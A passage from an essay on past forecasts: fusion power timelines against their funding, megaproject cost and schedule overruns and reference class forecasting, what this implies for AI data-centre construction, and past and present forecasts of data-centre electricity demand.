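| Accelerated | Researchers tackle many problems at once | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum | The government grants all reasonable requests | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

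Up to a point, a faster programme would have saved money, because its laboratories would have needed funding for fewer years. ERDA warned that a faster pace could also raise the risk of failure, and said it couldn't quantify the change in risk.

These dates were optimistic even with the money. ERDA treated the aggressive budget as its main case and called 1998 the earliest possible date for the plant under that budget. A single decision in 1979 to wait for more information could delay the plant to 2004 with the same funding.

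Congress then set official goals in *Public Law 96-386* (1980), which called for an engineering test device to be operating by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. The House had passed its version 365 to 7. The Department of Energy had opposed an earlier bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program*. But in September 1980 John Clarke, one of the department's senior fusion officials, told The Christian Science Monitor he was confident of delivering a clear concept for a prototype plant within ten years.

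The law called for $20 billion over 20 years. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) reports that the government never carried it out. The energy crisis was ending, and President Reagan, who took office three months after the law passed, had other priorities. *Reflections on Fusion's History* (Conn, 1999) argues that outside events like these caused every major rise and fall in fusion funding, and that scientific success was never enough by itself.

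The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, published the actual budgets along with the government's price indexes. In 1978 dollars, magnetic fusion received about $300 million in 1982 and $180 million in 1986. The moderate budget would have provided $403 million and $506 million in those years, and the aggressive one $755 million and $794 million. From 1978 through 1986, the programme received about 73% of the moderate budget and less than half of the aggressive one.

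### Was money the reason?

Stephen Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he has a stake in defending it. His defence holds for the demonstration plant. ERDA had said that a programme kept at the research-only level might never produce a practical plant, and from the early 1980s spending fell well short of every budget for which ERDA had given a date. The fact that no demonstration plant was built therefore doesn't refute ERDA's dates, though nothing has confirmed them either.

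Under all four of its larger budgets, the same plan gave 1981 as the date for showing that fusion was scientifically feasible. A large new tokamak at Princeton, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), would start up that year. From 1977 to 1981 the programme received about $1.59 billion in 1978 dollars, almost exactly what the moderate budget required. TFTR started a little late, in 1982. Officials expected it to reach breakeven (Q = 1), but its best Q, in the 1990s, was about 0.3.

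Breakeven dates also slipped while budgets were rising quickly. In 1973 officials expected magnetic breakeven in the late 1970s, and by 1979 they expected it in the mid-1980s. Over those six years, annual spending on magnetic fusion rose from $40 million to $355 million. The programme received 7% less than it requested in 1977 and 28% less in 1978, but managers protected the physics by making the deepest cuts in reactor engineering. GAO warned in 1979 that parts of the work were still basic research, so it was too early to assume that anyone had identified all the problems.

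One of those problems appeared two years later. Meade (2009), in *50 Years of Fusion Research*, describes how results from the late 1970s had made researchers hopeful that large tokamaks would hold their heat well. When they added stronger heaters in 1981, they found that the harder they heated the plasma, the faster it lost its heat. In 1982 came a welcome surprise, when a German team discovered a better way of running a tokamak. Planners in 1976 could not have foreseen either discovery, whatever their budget.

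Laser fusion is a better test of whether fusion forecasts failed for lack of money, because it kept much more of its funding than magnetic fusion did. The government paid for it mainly as weapons research and kept funding new machines while the magnetic programme shrank. In the late 1960s, idealised calculations suggested that breakeven would take about a thousand joules of laser energy. Experiments over the next two decades raised the estimate to millions of joules. The forecast of breakeven in 1978 therefore underestimated the laser energy required by a factor of a thousand or more.

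Delays caused by lack of money are hard to separate completely from delays caused by unsolved physics. In 1989 the Department of Energy withdrew its proposed Compact Ignition Tokamak because nobody could guarantee that the plasma would ignite, or keep itself hot without outside heating. Meade calculates from later knowledge that it would have ignited. A bigger budget could have settled the question sooner, but doubt about the answer was one reason not to spend the money.

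### Scoring a date that depends on a budget

To score a forecast date fairly, we need to know what money and other inputs the forecaster assumed. If the money never comes, the result counts neither for nor against the forecaster. But a forecaster who leaves out the condition can't fairly bring it up only after the date has passed.

Someone planning a power grid also needs to know how likely the condition is to be met. Suppose a forecaster in 1976 thought there was a 25% chance of the aggressive budget, a 50% chance of a plant by 1998 with that budget, and no chance without it. The overall chance would then be 12.5%. ERDA could have published such an estimate beside its table, and it would have been far more useful than the 1998 date alone. AI developers have received enormous sums, so AI forecasters will find it harder to blame a missed date on a lack of money.

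### Fast progress in the laboratory

Fusion researchers did make rapid progress. Dean's *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* reports that the fusion power produced in laboratories grew 100-million-fold between 1975 and 1995, to more than 10 megawatts. That is almost 27 doublings, or one about every nine months, close to the pace METR first measured for AI time horizons.

A forecaster who extended this trend in 1995 would have expected 2,500 megawatts, enough for a large power plant, by about 2001. Instead the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts in 1997, with a Q of 0.65, and no other tokamak beat either figure in the next 25 years. Improving much on these results required a larger machine, which governments didn't agree to build until the 2000s.

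The trend also measured only one of the things a plant needs. The machines of the 1990s could sustain their highest power for only a few seconds. ERDA's plan listed 21 areas that all had to be ready before a demonstration plant could open, so the slowest would determine the opening date. Only four were physics, and the rest included materials, tritium handling, maintenance and economics. If each area had an independent 95% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all 21 would be ready would be 34%.

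The best-known recent fusion result came on 5 December 2022, when researchers at the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The ratio of fusion energy to laser energy, called Q, was about 1.5. Meade's 2009 figures had put the expected Q at 10 to 20. The laser was already finished when the researchers began trying to ignite a pellet in 2010. A shot in 2025 reached a Q of about 4.

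For the 2022 shot, the laser system drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, about 100 times what the pellet produced. GAO estimated in 1979 that a laser power plant would need a Q above 20, about ten shots a second and at least 100,000 cheap, nearly perfect pellets a day. The 2022 result settled an important physics question, but it is little help in predicting when anyone will meet the other requirements.

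### ITER's slipping schedule

Seven partners, including the European Union and the United States, are building ITER, a large tokamak, in southern France. It should produce ten times as much fusion power as it takes to heat the plasma, but it won't generate electricity. In 2009 the plan was to produce the first plasma in 2018 and start using deuterium-tritium fuel in about 2022, though Meade already suspected that the fuel date would slip to 2027. By 2018 the managers planned to switch the machine on in 2025. In 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation to 2039.

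Between 2009 and 2024, the fuel date slipped by 17 years. The start dates are less comparable because the plan to start in 2034 begins with a more complete machine than the earlier plans did.

ITER's delays are hard to blame on a small budget. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's share of the cost alone at €25.8 billion, up €4.2 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*). Much of the recent delay came from the pandemic and faulty parts, including cracked cooling pipes and wall sections whose edges didn't line up for welding. Such delays and overruns are common in very large projects, and they would have threatened ERDA's dates too.

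Recent work on ITER has gone better. The main ring has nine modules, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the team had installed the sixth almost six months ahead of schedule. The seventh followed in late November, and the last two are due by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). That makes 2034 more believable, but the team still has years of other assembly and testing to do.

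The European Commission's December 2026 fusion strategy aims to have rules and financing ready by 2034 so that companies can build commercial plants. Unlike the date in the 1980 law, 2034 is not a target for producing electricity.

### Private companies and their own dates

Private companies have promised to move faster with smaller machines. One reason to take them seriously is that fusion power from a given volume of plasma rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, if other conditions stay the same. SPARC, a tokamak from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, has a field more than twice as strong as ITER's, so each cubic metre of plasma could produce over 20 times as much power. Smaller machines are also quicker to build and improve. Turchi thinks short development cycles helped electric rocket engines overcome a similar reputation for always being 30 years away.

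By late 2026, three of the best-known companies had each missed an early date:

| Company | Early date | What happened | Next major date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | SPARC running in 2025 | Moved to 2027 | Power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s |
| Helion | Electricity from its Polaris machine in 2024 | Polaris only started up at the end of 2024 | Electricity for Microsoft in 2028 |
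| TAE Technologies | Commercial technology by about 2024 | No commercial plant | First power in 2031 |

These delays are short compared with ITER's, but the companies have had less time to fall behind, and the dates that will be hardest to meet have not arrived yet. A shortage of money does not easily explain Commonwealth's delay, since the company has raised almost $3 billion. Commonwealth has yet to show that SPARC can pass breakeven, and the date for the Virginia plant is based on the assumption that it will.

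## Cost and schedule forecasts for megaprojects

ITER's schedule keeps slipping, but railways, bridges and dams also tend to finish late and over budget, even though their builders mostly use methods that already work. Megaprojects cost about a billion dollars or more and take years to plan and build. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, has collected the results of thousands of large and small projects and uses them to correct forecasts for new ones. The correction works fairly well for roads and railways. It can also help estimate when an AI data centre will open, but not how fast AI research will progress.

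### Measuring an overrun

A cost overrun is the actual cost minus the estimated cost, as a percentage of the estimate, after adjusting for inflation. The result depends heavily on the estimate used. Suppose planners first expect a bridge to cost £400 million, raise this to £500 million when the government decides to build it, and sign contracts for £600 million. If the bridge ends up costing £660 million, the overrun is 65%, 32% or 10%, respectively. Flyvbjerg uses the estimate at the decision to build because he wants to know whether the people who approved a project had accurate information.

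On this basis, *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares 11,011 projects of 23 types. The table shows nine of these types.

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
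| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

Flyvbjerg's best-known claim is that nine out of ten projects go over budget. It comes from 258 transport projects in 20 countries, and *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) adds that cost estimates hadn't improved in 70 years. But the claim doesn't hold for projects in general. In the 2026 data, 5,596 projects, or about 51%, went over budget. Nearly half the sample are IT projects, and a report for Britain's Department for Transport, *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), found that only about four in ten of those overran. This implies that roughly six in ten of the other projects did.

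Some types of megaproject do much worse. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time* (2026) found that all 23 Olympic Games with usable data since 1960 went over budget, by an average of 159%. Host cities are usually new to the job, and because they can't move the deadline, they have to spend more when work falls behind.

### The few projects that go very wrong

An average overrun can be a poor guide to a single project. The median IT project in the British report came in exactly on budget, but a minority overran so much that they pulled the average overrun far above zero. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,392 IT projects and found that the overruns follow a power law. It suggests that a fault in one component can spread to others that depend on it, and a computer simulation of this process produced the same kind of distribution.

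Under a power law, the chance that a project's final cost exceeds x times its estimate is proportional to x^(−α), at least for large x, so doubling x multiplies that chance by 2^(−α). The 2026 study estimates α at 2.63 for solar, wind, transmission and pipeline projects together. Among these projects, about one in six that reach a given large multiple of their estimate go on to reach twice that multiple. For all other projects, α is 0.97 and the share is about half.

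When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. The average never settles down as a forecaster adds past projects to the data, because a new disaster eventually outweighs everything before it. No real project can cost an infinite amount, since someone would cancel it first. The estimate of 0.97 is only just below 1 and comes from pooling 19 very different types of project, but it is still a good reason to plan for the bad cases as well as the average one.

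The promoters of the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unexpected costs, but the tunnel cost 80% more to build than forecast. Financing costs ran 140% over, and revenue was half the forecast. The Sydney Opera House cost 1,400% more than forecast and opened in 1973, ten years late. Investors in the tunnel lost a great deal of money, but few Australians now regret the opera house, so a large overrun doesn't always mean a project was a mistake.

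Schedules slip too, though usually by less than costs. Half of the rail projects in the British report took at least 20% longer than planned, and a fifth took at least 61% longer. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that a fifth of projects overran their schedules by more than 100%, and a fifth of nuclear projects overran their budgets by more than 200 to 300%.

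### Why solar farms do better than nuclear plants

Flyvbjerg attributes the gap between solar and nuclear power to modularity, which may also help explain why solar panels became cheaper and reactors didn't. Repeating one small unit gives builders practice and limits the damage from faults, since a fault in one panel doesn't spread to the others.

The statistical test is weaker than it looks, because nobody has a good way to measure modularity. Flyvbjerg and colleagues classed the four project types with the lowest average overruns as modular and put the other 19 in a second group. They had engineering reasons for this choice, but it guaranteed that the modular group would have the lower average overrun (12%, against 54%). Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects and solar farms only 41, so the striking result for solar rests on little data.

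### Honest optimism and deliberate underestimates

Researchers usually give two explanations for low estimates. One is optimism bias, in which planners believe their low estimates because they concentrate on the details of their own project and overlook how often similar ones ran into trouble. The other is strategic misrepresentation, in which planners know the likely cost but give a lower one to win approval or money.

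*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a clear case of optimism bias involving the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Everyone wrote down privately how long the work would take, so nobody had a reason to lie. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but hadn't used it in his own estimate. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years.

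There is also good evidence of deception. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes a planner who admitted to the researcher Martin Wachs that he had repeatedly lowered cost figures and raised passenger figures to please a local politician seeking a federal grant. When the project disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Another planner said that planners often know a budget is too low, but that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

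Interviews can show that deception happens, but not how much of the average overrun it causes. Planners' private estimates would be better evidence. If a planner's private estimate is accurate but the published one is low, the planner is misrepresenting the cost. If both are equally low, optimism is the more likely cause. Researchers could also check whether forecasts improve when forecasters are penalized for their errors.

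A British review from 2002 came close to this second test. It found average overruns of 47% on conventional public projects and 1% on 11 privately financed ones, where investors bore more of the risk. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) looked at eight later privately financed projects and found an average overrun of 9%, compared with 4% for conventional projects. These samples are too small to settle the question.

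### How approval favours low estimates

Projects can consistently overrun even when forecasts are unbiased, if governments choose those with the lowest estimates. Suppose ten cities each propose a tram line that would really cost £100 million. Their estimates are honest and correct on average, with a standard deviation of £20 million, and the government funds the line with the lowest estimate. That estimate will be about £69 million on average, so the winning line will overrun by around 45%. Flyvbjerg argues that consistent overruns must come from bias, because honest estimates would be too high about as often as too low, but this ignores how governments choose projects.

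Bidders at auctions face the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winner is often whoever made the largest error. This selection effect could also help explain why overruns persisted despite decades of better data, since choosing among estimates will favour low ones as long as the estimates contain any error.

Deliberate underestimates make cost forecasts worse. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) calls the process "survival of the unfittest", because the projects that look best on paper tend to have the most inflated benefits and the most understated costs. An honest city that raises its estimate will lose funding to one that doesn't. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that the first budget for a civic project is "really just a down payment", and that nothing would be approved if people knew the real cost.

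The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them, so ignorance helps useful projects get started. Flyvbjerg replies that Hirschman studied only 11 projects and picked ones with unexpected successes. Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic about benefits. Rail projects in Flyvbjerg's early data cost 45% more than forecast and attracted 51% fewer passengers, so solving problems after the start evidently didn't rescue most of them.

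### Reference class forecasting, step by step

Kahneman's team could have started from the record of similar teams instead of from its own plan. Reference class forecasting turns this into a procedure with three steps:

1. Find a group of similar finished projects. It must be large enough to give reliable statistics but narrow enough for the comparison to make sense.
2. Work out how often projects in the group overran by each amount.
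3. Place the new project in that distribution, and add enough to its estimate to give the desired chance of staying within budget.

The amount added is called an uplift. Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, and its guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, still tells planners to base the adjustment on statistics from similar projects.

Suppose a company plans a railway and estimates the cost at £500 million, with no allowance for risk. In the 2020 British data, half of rail projects overran the estimate made at the final decision by 19% or less, and 80% overran it by 60% or less. A budget with a 50% chance of being enough is therefore £500 million × 1.19, or £595 million. For an 80% chance, the company needs £500 million × 1.60, or £800 million. The table gives the same calculation for a road and for estimates made at the earliest stage of planning.

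| £500 million project | Budget for a 50% chance | Budget for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Railway, final decision | £595 million | £800 million |
| Railway, earliest stage | £595 million | £1,105 million |
| Road, final decision | £580 million | £735 million |
| Road, earliest stage | £580 million | £1,040 million |

The same method works for dates. If the company expects to build the railway in six years, it has a 50% chance of finishing within 7.2 years and an 80% chance of finishing within about 9.7. A government with many projects can budget for roughly the average outcome, because savings on some will offset overruns on others, but a company with only one project needs the larger allowance.

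According to these figures, years of planning reduce the risk of a very large overrun but not the size of the typical one. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The report's 80% uplift is exactly 61 percentage points higher at the earliest stage than at the final decision for railways, roads, bridges and buildings alike. Separate data for each type would be unlikely to give the same difference four times, so the early figures probably come from one adjustment applied to all four.

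The uplifts also depend on the sample. In 2004 the British data contained only 46 rail projects, and the uplifts were 40% for a 50% chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. With 355 projects, the first uplift fell by half and the second hardly changed. A reference class gives a better starting point than a single plan, but its uplifts are still estimates.

### Does the method work?

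The first practical use was on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk, for a total of about £320 million. In 2004 the engineering firm Arup applied the British uplifts and estimated a 50% chance that the line would cost no more than £357 million and an 80% chance that it would cost no more than £400 million. Arup warned that even these figures might be too low because planning was at an early stage. Edinburgh opened a shortened tram route in 2014, three years late and far over budget.

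The tram alone can't show that the method failed, because a budget with an 80% chance of being enough should still be exceeded one time in five. Park examined 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003, when the Treasury began to require such adjustments. The average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in the 2002 review of earlier projects. The budgets were meant to have a 50% chance of being enough, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. With only 39 projects, the gap between 50% and 62% could easily be chance, so the forecasts were reasonably well calibrated.

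American planners did worse with a different method. They used computer simulations to set budgets that should have been enough 70% of the time, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within them, a shortfall unlikely to be due to chance.

The British projects didn't necessarily become cheaper to build. If a project used to cost 38% more than its budget, raising the budget by 31% would reduce the overrun to 5% with no change in the actual cost. The forecast would still be more accurate. But contractors may also spend more because budgets are larger, and Park's comparison can't rule this out. Park also compares a varied group of earlier projects with a later group made up mostly of roads, and leaves out cancelled projects.

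Other evidence supports the same conclusion. An official note, *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note*, reports that British rail costs rose by only 7% on average between planning stages with the uplifts and contingencies then in use. The 2020 report also cites a study of 420 buildings in Turkey, in which reference class forecasts were the most accurate early in a project.

### The critique by Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui

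In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called several of Flyvbjerg's findings myths. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors published a long, angry reply.

The two sides disagree about the baseline partly because they want to know different things. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer to measure overruns from the budget when contracts are signed, which usually makes them smaller. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept this as a fair test of contractors but rightly reject it as a test of the information available to whoever approved the project. Likewise, an AI forecast made in 2020 and one made a month before the event shouldn't count as equally good just because both turn out to be correct.

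Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also blame overruns on changes of scope, such as a longer tunnel or an extra station, which don't necessarily mean the original estimate was wrong. Flyvbjerg's team answers that planners know scope changes are common and should allow for them. This is a good argument when setting a budget, because the funder has to pay for the extra station regardless of who requested it. It is less convincing as proof of bias, since a planner may have priced the original design correctly.

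The critics' best point is that the original 258 projects were chosen because they had usable data. Flyvbjerg had said from the start that they probably didn't represent all projects. He argues that the true overruns are larger, because well-run organisations keep better records and share them more willingly. That is plausible, but some of his data come from public auditors, who may pay more attention to projects in trouble, and this could make overruns look larger than they are. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and outsiders can't check much of the data because the owners often insist on confidentiality.

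Later data support both sides to some extent. Between the early sample and the 2026 one, average overruns fell only from 45% to 39% for rail and from 20% to 15% for roads, so the main finding has held up. The "nine out of ten" figure no longer holds, although Love's own study of 58 Australian transport projects, cited in the reply, found overruns in 95% of them.

### Projects that kept their dates

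On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. A draft of the speech had aimed for 1967, but NASA wanted more time. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, so the project took about a quarter longer than it would have if it had finished at the end of 1967. An overrun of that size is normal for a large project. The extra two years covered delays such as the long pause in crewed flights after a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967. NASA's head, James Webb, had also asked for about $20 billion, far more than the agency's early estimates. The programme cost about $25 billion.

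The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. It finished in April 2003, more than two years early, and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The finished sequence covered about 92% of the genome, because the methods of the time couldn't read the rest. Other researchers completed it in 2022, 17 years after the original deadline.

Apollo and the Human Genome Project both had a goal that outsiders could check, reliable funding and a deadline that left some room for delays. Their researchers understood the basic science at the start. The two projects kept to their schedules in different ways. Apollo spent heavily to develop rockets, spacecraft and launch sites at the same time, and NASA's share of federal spending passed 4% in 1966. Like building a solar farm, the genome project involved repeating one small task many millions of times, and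 better machines kept making each repetition cheaper. A private rival, Celera, gave it another reason to hurry after 1998.

Less famous projects have also met their targets. Flyvbjerg lists the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, extensions to the Madrid metro and the Paris–Lyon high-speed railway, which at least kept to its budget. He says successes are too rare for a statistical study. He estimates that one project in ten meets its budget, one in ten its schedule and one in ten its promised benefits, so only one in a thousand meets all three. But this calculation assumes that the three are independent, and Flyvbjerg's data show that delays raise costs. About half the projects in the 2026 data were within budget, so the share that meets all three targets must be much higher than one in a thousand.

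### What this means for AI data centres

By late 2026, the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and had committed to spending much more. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion over four years. Many AI timelines assume that these data centres will open roughly on schedule.

Early results from individual sites are mixed. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days, after hearing it would take up to two years. It saved time by using an empty factory. At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, the builder expected to power the first two buildings by mid-2025. The first racks of chips arrived that June, and the builder announced at the end of September that the site was running. Another Texas site meant for OpenAI, in Denton, fell several months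 behind in 2025, partly because of bad weather. Three sites are far too few for a reference class, and companies advertise their fastest projects.

Flyvbjerg's 23 types don't include data centres. Fusion analysts have a similar problem, since nobody has built a fusion power plant. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how they borrow overrun figures from other large projects, and acknowledges that the risks may not carry over. For data centres, ordinary buildings are probably the closest class with schedule data. Half of those in the British report took no more than 5% longer than planned, and 80% took no more than 68% longer. If a company promises a data centre in 24 months, these figures give a 50% chance that it will be ready within about 25 months and an 80% chance within about 40.

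Construction uplifts should apply to only part of the budget because much of the money goes on chips. Suppose a $10 billion site includes $6 billion of chips at a fixed price and $4 billion of construction. With the British uplifts for buildings, 13% and 84%, applied only to construction, the company would need about $10.5 billion for a 50% chance of staying within budget and $13.4 billion for an 80% chance. Applying the 84% uplift to the whole $10 billion would give $18.4 billion, which is probably much too high.

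Data centres are closer in design to solar farms than to nuclear plants. Builders repeat the same halls, racks and cooling units, and can apply what they learn from one hall to the next. A company can also start using the first hall while it builds the others, whereas a half-finished reactor produces nothing. The power supply is less modular because each site needs its own grid connection or generators. Data centres' electricity demand may also cause delays that building statistics don't capture. A new generation of chips can force builders to redesign the cooling and wiring halfway through construction. It therefore seems reasonable to expect overruns between those of solar farms and ordinary buildings, with the largest risk at sites that need a new power plant.

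These factors don't measure how fast AI research will go, so it would be a mistake to add 20% or 60% to an AI timeline because railways run late by that much. A railway's builders have a route, a design and a list of work, so they can compare the plan with the result, but nobody has such a list for human-level AI. Researchers may find a shortcut that makes most of the expected work unnecessary, or discover a problem that no one expected.

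Construction delays matter for forecasts that depend on a particular data centre. If a forecaster expects a new ability from a model that will be trained at a site due to open in January 2028, and the site opens 16 months late, that model will be late too. But the ability may still arrive on time if developers use another site or if algorithmic progress lets them train the model with less computation. To correct forecasts of research progress, we need a reference class of past forecasts about AI.

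## Predicted shortages of electricity and training data for computing

AI developers need electricity to run their computers and text to train their models, and forecasters have predicted shortages of both. In 1999 two writers warned that computers would soon use half of America's electricity. They were far off. The world's data centres used hardly more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, though their use is now rising quickly. In 2022 researchers estimated that language models would use up the best human writing by 2026. Training sets grew about as fast as the researchers expected, but the models kept improving.

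### Half the grid within ten years

In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills (reprinted in Mills and Lovins, 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). Huber and Mills calculated that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. At that rate, a four-gigabyte film would take 2,000 pounds.

American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* quotes the rest of Huber and Mills's arithmetic. They estimated that at least 100 million devices on the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 8% of American demand, and that making and running all other chips and computers brought the total to 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Their figures for internet devices imply that the average device used 2,900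 kilowatt-hours a year, as much as a 330-watt appliance running day and night.

Jonathan Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues checked the assumptions behind these figures. More than half of Mills's total came from three categories, including the mainframes he assumed were running large dot-com sites. *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999) replaced his assumptions with measured data where it was available, which reduced the total by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of American electricity. Koomey's group also thought Mills was asking the wrong question, because offices buy computers for many reasons and nobody can say how much of the electricity they use is for the internet. In 2001 the group instead estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2% of American electricity, or 3% with telephone equipment and electronics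 factories included.

The 8% figure spread anyway. George W. Bush used it in a campaign speech in 2000, and Interactive Week found it in reports from investment banks and gas companies. Koomey complained in a Berkeley Lab rebuttal (2000) that an analysis based on wrong data had become conventional wisdom. Mills wrote the original report for a group with coal-industry funding, according to the introduction to his exchange with Lovins, but the measurements are a better reason to reject it.

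By 2010 data centres used about 2% of American electricity and 1.3% of the world's, according to Trellis. Critics often compare that 2% with the forecast of half, which isn't quite fair, because Huber and Mills also counted office computers and chip factories, which would add a few percentage points. Huber and Mills overestimated both the starting share, which they put at 13% when it was about 3%, and its growth. Starting from 3%, the growth they expected would have brought the share to about 12%.

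### Why demand stayed flat, and why it stopped

In 2020 Eric Masanet, Koomey and three colleagues published a study of data centres worldwide in the journal Science. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing that data centres did rose 6.5-fold, while their electricity use rose by only 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh. If computing grows by a fraction g each year and the electricity needed for each unit of it falls by a fraction e, total use changes by a factor of

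(1 + g)(1 − e)

a year. Masanet's figures imply that g was about 26% and e about 20%, so the factor was 1.26 × 0.80, or almost exactly 1.

Electricity demand was flat because growth in computing happened to cancel out gains in efficiency, and a change in either rate was enough to end that. If the electricity used per unit of computing still falls by 20% a year, but computing grows by 46% a year instead of 26%, electricity use rises by 17% a year. Some of the efficiency gains also came from a move that companies could make only once, from half-empty back rooms to large, well-run data centres. Older data centres often used about as much electricity for cooling and other overheads as for computing. The best data centres had already cut these overheads to about a tenth of the electricity used for computing, so they had little left to save.

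Masanet and colleagues claimed only that known efficiency improvements could offset the electricity needed for the next doubling of computing. At the pace of the 2010s, that doubling would take about three years, so their evidence supported flat demand only until the early 2020s. Readers who took the study as proof that computing would never need much more power extended the trend further than the study supported.

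Berkeley Lab made a similar mistake in 2016, when it expected American data centres' electricity demand to stay nearly flat until 2020. Its next report, in December 2024, found that demand had tripled from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, largely because companies had installed servers with AI chips that use a lot of power. Arman Shehabi, who led that report and had worked on the 2020 study with Masanet and Koomey, told Berkeley Lab's news service how much the industry had changed since his team examined it in 2016.

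Mills thinks that efficiency causes the growth. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Mills (2025) cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that better steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Whether this happens with computing depends on how much more of it people use when each unit needs less electricity. If a unit needs 20% less electricity and people use 25% more computing, total electricity use doesn't change. If they use 50% more, it rises by 20%. In the 2010s, the extra computing roughly cancelled out the savings. AI developers respond more strongly. They tend to use any saving for more computation, because a larger training run usually gives them a better model.

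That doesn't make the 1999 forecast correct. Mills told Congress that new data centres might need 70 to 130 gigawatts more capacity than grid planners had expected. Even if they drew that much extra power around the clock, they would use 610 to 1,140 TWh a year, only about 15 to 27% of present American consumption.

### What the official projections say now

Data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total electricity demand grew by 3% (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). Use by data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50% (Jones, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). In April 2025 the IEA expected all data centres to use about 945 TWh in 2030, slightly more than Japan's entire consumption (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025). By November 2026 its main projection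 for 2030 was roughly 1,000 TWh (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Reaching that level requires growth of about 16% a year from 2025, slightly less than the 2025 rate.

American projections have also risen. The table compares Berkeley Lab's projections, the latest of which is in the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), with one from *Powering Intelligence 2026* by EPRI, the utilities' research institute.

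| Forecaster | Published | Year forecast | Data centres' share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | December 2024 | 2028 | 6.7–12% |
| Berkeley Lab | June 2026 | 2030 | 11.8% (range 9.5–15.3%) |
| EPRI | 2026 | 2030 | 9–17% |

EPRI's range for 2030 is 60% higher than in its previous scenarios. The range is partly based on announced plans, which companies can cancel. Some developers also ask several utilities to supply the same project. American utilities have overbuilt before, when they trusted the electricity forecasts of the early 1970s.

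Researchers disagree about how much electricity data centres use today. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, reports Berkeley Lab's estimate of roughly 4.5% of American electricity, and EPRI's estimate is 4 to 5%. But *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*, from The Deep Dive, gives the IEA's figure as 7%, already above the 6% that the IEA had projected for 2026. Canary Media reports that the Energy Institute, an industry body, counted 313 TWh for 2025, which is also about 7%. The higher estimates are about one and a half times the lower ones, so a forecast with the right growth rate but the wrong starting level could miss 2030 use by that much.

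### How much text is there?

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large amounts of text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated when the largest training runs would need all the suitable text that people have written. Training doesn't use up text the way an engine burns oil, so "running out" means only that the next model can't train on more human writing than the last one did.

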